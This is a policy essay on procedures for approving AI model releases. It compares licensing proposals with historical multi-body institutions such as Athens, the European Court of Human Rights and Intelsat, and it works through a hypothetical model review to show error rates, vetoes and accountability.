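|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The company; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Classified level of hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None |
| Letter of 12 June | Commerce secretary | National security concern, without published details | None | The under secretary; limited court review |
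| GPT-5.6 request | The company, under government pressure | None published | None; it lasted 13 days | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Imminent catastrophic risk | Order possible whenever the risk arises | Federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | The court's timetable | A higher court |
| Rasser's agency | The agency | A finding that outsiders have checked | 30 days before release; 72 hours in an emergency | Federal courts |
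| De Mooy's standards | The reviewing authority | Published thresholds | A fixed maximum, then release by default | Another government authority |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk | No approval before release | EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Its own published framework | Report due by the day of release | Courts, if the state seeks a fine |

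### Licensing and the concentration of power

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, objects that licensing would concentrate too much power. A government that can refuse a licence can threaten to refuse one to get other things it wants. If a month's delay would cost a company $200 million, an official could demand any concession that would cost it less, perhaps an end to the company's limits on military use. The official would never have to refuse a licence, so a court would have no refusal to review.

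The danger is realistic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. There is no public evidence that the June letter was retaliation, but some observers suspected it, and the suspicion was hard to dispel because no reasons were published. If a licensing agency had existed, the same administration could have used it to pressure Anthropic before every release.

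The Cato Institute complains that executive discretion over AI models lacks limits. The events of June support this. Lutnick's letter had no published standard of proof, no expiry date and no independent review, and it applied to one company although other companies' models could do the same thing. The administration took two AI models off the market ten days after promising not to license them.

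Rasser and De Mooy reply that these are reasons to define the government's power in law. They argue that without a process, officials act through whatever powers they already have, and companies comply because resisting would be worse for them. Rasser also answers the fear that developers would capture an agency. He argues that capture already happened in June, when the government acted on one company's claims about another's product without a trusted way to check them.

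Their reply is convincing only if the government would otherwise keep its present powers. If the courts ruled that using a hosted model is not an export, the government would lose its strongest tool. A licensing law would then give it power it lacked, and Ball's objection would be much stronger. If the courts upheld the June letter, officials could already stop almost any American company's hosted model, and a statute with deadlines and appeals could restrain them.

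But a new statute would restrain officials only if it made its procedure the only way to restrict a hosted model on safety grounds, and let companies go to court quickly if officials tried another. If Congress created Rasser's agency and left the export rules alone, a commerce secretary who disliked the agency's decision could send another letter. The president might also be able to dismiss the agency's leaders despite their fixed terms.

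## Combining the bodies in one procedure

A law on AI releases could let an assembly set the standard, reviewers gather the evidence and a board decide, instead of giving all the authority to one agency. Some older institutions divided single decisions in a similar way.

### Athens

In the fourth century BC, Athens split most decisions among bodies of different sizes, all closed to women, slaves and foreigners. A council of 500 citizens, drawn by lot, prepared business for the Assembly. The Assembly was open to any citizen, usually drew about 6,000, and voted on decrees. After a reform at the end of the fifth century, it could no longer pass laws itself and could only call for a panel, typically of 1,001 citizens drawn by lot, to vote on them. Courts of 501 or more could overturn what the other bodies had passed. In *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, Bouricius (2013) sees the second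 vote as a safeguard because it gave people time to recover from a skilled speech.

Hansen (1981) argues in *Initiative and Decision* that the Athenians separated starting a decision from making it. The Assembly could not call its own meetings or decide anything that the council had not discussed first. The council could settle only routine matters, and panels and courts only voted. Officials prepared decisions and carried them out, but other people made them, which is close to the division that Fama and Jensen later found in companies.

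In Athens, new laws took longer to pass than decrees. According to *Athenian Constitutionalism* (2019), a blog post summarising the historian Mirko Canevaro's work, the Assembly first voted on whether anyone could propose new laws. Volunteers then published their drafts for a month before the Assembly set a date for the panel. An assembly overseeing AI releases could copy the first step by deciding whether the existing standard needs changing before any company's lawyers propose a new one.

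Bouricius writes that the panels voted by secret ballot, but Hansen (1985), in *Athenian "Nomothesia"*, concludes that they voted by show of hands. The difference matters to anyone copying the system, because a secret ballot makes it harder for a briber to check how a bribed voter voted.

### Bouricius's modern version

Bouricius proposes a similar division for modern lawmaking. Volunteers form as many panels of about a dozen people as their numbers allow, and each panel drafts a bill. A review panel of about 150 people, drawn by lot from those willing to serve, hears experts and combines the drafts into a final bill. Its members serve for perhaps three years and cannot choose their subject. A jury of at least 400 citizens then hears the arguments for and against the bill and votes in secret, without discussion. Jury service is compulsory and lasts at most a week.

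Three other councils, also drawn by lot, manage the process. An agenda council chooses the subjects, a rules council makes the rules, and a third council supervises the staff and hears complaints about biased presentations. Citizens can also force a subject onto the agenda by petition. The rules council decides how many signatures they need, because the agenda council would be tempted to set the number too high to protect its own power.

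Bouricius thinks that no single body can resolve five conflicts:

- A body that mirrors the population must include reluctant members, but keen ones work harder.
- Short terms make corruption difficult, but long terms let members learn the subject.
- Letting anyone contribute brings in useful information, but the people keenest to speak often have special interests.
- Discussion helps people solve problems, but it can also make them copy one another.
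- A body that sets its own agenda, drafts its own bills and votes on them has more democratic power, but a few charismatic members may come to dominate it.

His panels and juries fall on opposite sides of each conflict. For example, the reviewers serve long enough to learn, while the jurors leave before anyone can build influence over them. But three years also gives the reviewers time to acquire the careers and political friends that worry Bagg.

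The fourth conflict is harder to avoid than Bouricius suggests, because all 400 jurors hear the same presentation and can share its mistakes, as can a board that relies on one dossier. No country has tried the whole design, which he offers as a reference for people to borrow from. For AI, the most useful part is probably separating those who draft a standard from those who vote on it.

### One judge or seventeen

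The European Court of Human Rights may use one, three, seven or 17 judges, depending on the case, as its *Simplified case-processing flow chart by judicial formation* shows. A single judge can dismiss a complaint that clearly fails the court's conditions, but cannot rule against a government. Three judges handle questions that earlier cases have settled, and seven handle harder ones. The Grand Chamber of 17, some of them drawn by lot, hears cases that raise a serious question of interpretation or might contradict an earlier judgment.

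Nobody can apply to the Grand Chamber directly. According to the court's *Judicial formations & Administrative entities*, either side can ask for a referral within three months of a judgment by seven judges, and a panel of judges decides whether to grant it. Five senior judges deal with urgent requests for temporary protection.

The European Court of Human Rights introduced single judges in 2010, and within five years they had helped it clear a backlog of more than 100,000 hopeless cases. An AI regulator could let one reviewer approve minor updates to hosted models and reserve its full board for new models. Companies would have an incentive to describe major updates as minor, so the reviewer would need the power to refer cases to the board. A single reviewer should never approve the publication of weights, because published weights can't be recalled if the decision was wrong.

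### Intelsat

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, built the first global system of communications satellites. Its permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), set up an assembly in which every member state had one vote. The assembly considered general policy and mostly made recommendations. A board of about 20 governors ran the system, and each governor's share of the vote depended on how much their country had invested, up to 40% of the total.

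The board tried to agree unanimously. If it failed, an important decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors regardless of their weight. A country with 40% of the weighted votes could block the first route alone, but needed three allies to block the second. The treaty also barred each body from overturning or delaying another's decisions unless the treaty specifically allowed it. A similar rule would stop an AI assembly from reopening every verdict of an expert board, but the assembly would need a specific power to act if the board ignored the assembly's standard.

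Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat shows how the United States can share control of a strategic technology and still gain from it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Forethought acknowledges that the comparison has limits. AGI would matter far more militarily than communications satellites did, so governments would be less willing to share it.

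A later sketch, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives the United States 52% of the votes and eight other founding countries 15% between them. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Nothing important could therefore pass without the United States. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67%, just enough to act without anyone else. But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought all of the 23% on offer, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, more than two-thirds, and only the need for the founders' consent would restrain it.

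The sketch also suggests enforcing the vote through encryption, if the technology allows. Each founder would keep part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. The sketch's author expects many of the details to be wrong.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that gives an assembly, an expert board and rotating reviewers each a defined power over AI releases, although Sahoo and Chhawacharia combine citizen panels with committees that can suspend a system. Forethought's project has no citizens' assembly or rotating reviewers.

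### An illustration with an invented model

This example procedure, with invented numbers, shows how the three bodies could work together. Each year an assembly of 150 citizens, drawn by lot, chooses among complete standards drafted by hospitals, developers and security firms. This year's standard allows a release only if the upper estimate of the chance of a serious attack in the first year is below 5%.

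When a company submits a model, a public office draws three reviewers from a list of people qualified to test it. They report to a board of nine experts, which needs seven votes to approve the release. Seven was the right threshold in the earlier example where a harmful release did 1,000 times as much harm as a safe release did good.

A jury of 25 assembly members, drawn by lot, can then veto the approval, but only if the board did not apply the assembly's standard. The jurors read the board's reasons but not the dangerous details, and a veto needs 17 votes. Finally, the company or anyone the decision affects can appeal to three judges, who can send a decision back to the board once but cannot approve or refuse a model themselves.

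Heron 3 finds and repairs flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, but it could also attack those systems. Its developer wants to sell access to anyone over the internet.

| Day | Step | What happens to Heron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company submits the model, and the office draws the reviewers | The company asks for general access |
| 2–14 | The reviewers test the model | They finish the hospital tests, but a server fails during the power-grid tests |
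| 15 | The report is due | It arrives without the power-grid results, and the reviewers get two more days |
| 17 | The extension ends | The tests are still unfinished, so the power-grid tools must stay off |
| 18–20 | The board members file their own judgments, then discuss and vote | They vote 6 to 3 for general access, one vote short, and 8 to 1 for access by verified security firms |
| 21–24 | The jury considers a veto | The dissenting member objects that the estimate leaves out stolen accounts. Eight jurors vote for a veto, so the approval stands |
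| 25–29 | The judges hear appeals | The company appeals for general access, but the judges find no error |
| 30 | The release begins | Verified firms get Heron 3 without the power-grid tools |

On day 41, criminals steal a security firm's password and use Heron 3 to attack a clinic. One board member is always on duty for emergencies, as at Strasbourg, and she suspends the hospital tools for 72 hours, the longest suspension she can order alone. The board then votes 7 to 2 to extend the suspension for up to 14 days. An extension needs only five votes, but after one passes, the tools can return only with seven votes, as for a new release. The company makes every user log in with a physical security key, and on day 52 the board votes 8 to 1 to restore the tools.

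The dissenting member had been right, but the jury had no grounds for a veto because the assembly's standard did not mention stolen accounts. A wider veto might have prevented the attack, but it would also have let 25 people with no security training overrule the board on a technical question. A better remedy is for the assembly to cover stolen accounts in its next standard.

Thirty days is a short time for so many steps. Hassabis would allow up to 30 days for the tests and assessment alone, whereas the reviewers of Heron 3 had 13 days, plus two more when a server failed. Hearing the appeals while the jury sits would free four days for testing.

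### When two bodies must both agree

The reviewers in the illustration cannot refuse a model. Giving them that power would reduce the share of harmful models approved but increase the share of safe models rejected. If the two bodies err independently, the share of harmful models that both approve is a₁ × a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the shares that each would approve alone. The share of safe models that at least one rejects is r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the shares that each would reject alone.

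Suppose every reviewer and board member is right 80% of the time and the reviewers decide by majority. The reviewers would approve 10.4% of harmful models and reject 10.4% of safe ones. The table shows the results of combining their vote with the board's, first with independent errors and then with misleading evidence. When a dossier is misleading, each person who relies on it is right only 20% of the time.

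| Who must approve | Evidence | Harmful models approved | Safe models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board, 7 votes | Independent errors | 0.031% | 26% |
| Board, 7 votes, and reviewers | Independent errors | 0.0033% | 34% |
| Board, 6 votes, and reviewers | Independent errors | 0.032% | 18% |
| Board, 7 votes | 5% of dossiers mislead | 3.7% | 30% |
| Board, 7 votes, and reviewers | The same dossier, which misleads both 5% of the time | 3.3% | 37% |
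| Board, 7 votes, and reviewers | Separate dossiers, each misleading 5% of the time | 0.53% | 40% |

If errors are independent, the reviewers' vote cuts false approvals to about a tenth. The regulator could then lower the board's threshold to six votes. Harmful models would get through about as often as with the board alone, but the two bodies would reject 18% of safe models instead of 26%.

If both bodies rely on the same dossier, the second vote reduces false approvals only from 3.7% to 3.3% and raises false rejections from 30% to 37%. This is the more realistic case, because the board in the illustration relies on the reviewers' report. A second team that ran its own tests would prevent many more false approvals, but it would cost more and lead to more rejected models.

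### Who controls the agenda

Whoever decides what a body considers can influence its answer. According to Canevaro (2019), *On what the Council of 500 did and did not do*, about half of the fourth-century Athenian decrees that survive on stone were council proposals that the Assembly approved without discussion. The other half came from the Assembly, either because the council had invited discussion without proposing anything or because the Assembly had not accepted its proposal. The council therefore had a lot of influence but could not dictate the result. The Athenians did not carve every decree in stone, so the true proportions may differ.

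In the illustration, Heron 3's developer chooses the date and the form of release. Asking for general access first makes access for verified firms look like a compromise, and some board members may vote for the compromise after disappointing the company on general access. The board could reduce this effect by voting on the narrowest form of release first.

The people who draft the standards have even more influence, because the assembly can only choose between their drafts. If hospitals, developers and security firms all ignored bank fraud, the assembly could not add it. Bouricius's petition would help, as long as none of the three groups decided how many signatures it needed.

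### Deadlock and the default outcome

A deadlock between the bodies still has a result, because the model is either on sale or not while they disagree. Intelsat, the satellite consortium, addressed deadlock in its first agreement. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but some important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so with their support the United States could approve a launch that the European members opposed. The European members could delay the launch but not block it indefinitely.

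Lowering the vote threshold over time makes sense for a budget, since an organisation cannot work without one, but it would be dangerous for approving models. If Heron 3 needed only six votes after 60 days, its developer could get general access by waiting, even though the model would be no safer. A six-vote rule lets through about ten times as many harmful models as a seven-vote rule.

What happens when a body fails to act should depend on the decision. If the assembly cannot agree on a standard, last year's could remain in force, although developers who liked it would then gain from prolonging the argument. If a reviewer missed her deadline, a minor update to a hosted model could go ahead, but weights should stay private. An emergency stop should lapse unless the board extends it. Time that reviewers spend waiting for the company should not count toward their deadline, because a company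 that could benefit from a missed deadline would otherwise have a reason to answer slowly.

### Too many vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for any person or body whose consent a change requires. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that adding a veto player never makes the status quo easier to change, and usually makes it harder to change if the new player wants something different from the others. A new player whose views fall within the range of theirs makes no difference.

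Counting committees can be a misleading way to count independent checks. Montesquieu observed that Venice's separate councils were all drawn from the same nobility, which made them almost a single power. A hospital association and an AI developer, by contrast, would hold two separate vetoes. Several moderate vetoes can also add up to a very strict system. If five bodies could each block a release, and each independently rejected 10% of safe models, 41% of safe models would never reach the public.

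Vetoes protect people from a new model only until its release. After that, the model stays on sale until every body whose agreement is required decides to withdraw it, so each additional body makes people less safe. This is why one board member can suspend Heron 3's tools but seven must approve them. Tsebelis also argues that courts and agencies become more independent when many players would have to agree to overrule them. A board could drift from the assembly's standard for years if the assembly, parliament and the government all had to agree to correct it.

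Adding bodies drawn by lot to a system with an elected parliament also risks permanent conflict between the two. newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition*, a summary of Bouricius's design, leaves open whether this would happen. It answers the complaint that so many bodies are too complicated by pointing out that each member has a simpler job than an elected politician, but this does not help a small company that has to deal with all the bodies.

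### When nobody answers for the result

After the attack on the clinic, everyone involved with Heron 3 had a reasonable excuse. The assembly had not thought of stolen accounts. The reviewers had tested the model but not the security of customers' passwords. The board had applied the standard, and the jury could only check that it had done so. The company could say that it had obeyed all of them.

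In Hansen's account, voters in the Athenian Assembly were anonymous and could not be held responsible, but the citizen who made a proposal could be. A court could fine him for proposing an unlawful decree even after thousands of people had voted for it. This gave him a reason to check the law first, though it also gave his political enemies a way to attack him.

One board member could write and sign the reasons for each approval, much like the named decision owner that Rosenbacke and colleagues want inside laboratories. Before Heron 3's release, that member would have had to answer the warning about stolen accounts in writing. The company should also remain liable for harm after an approval, because otherwise it would have little reason to look for dangers the standard left out.

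### Companies that move abroad

A developer of hosted models would gain little by moving to a country without such a procedure if the law covers every model on sale in the country that has one, wherever the developer is based, as the EU's AI Act does for the EU market. Suppose Heron 3's developer earns $3 billion a year from customers in the country with the procedure, and the resulting delays cost it $200 million a year. It could avoid that cost only by giving up the $3 billion.

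The law would have much less effect on published weights, because a developer could publish them abroad and people at home could download them within hours. A developer could also move its research and use its most dangerous models internally, where a law on sales would not apply.

Under Forethought's plan, member countries would forbid unapproved training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and countries that refused to stop such runs would lose access to AI-related trade. This threat would be somewhat credible because the founders would include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the computer-chip industry depends on. But an efficient developer might build a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. The organisation could change the threshold as training methods improved, but it would have to notice the improvement before the developer built such a model.
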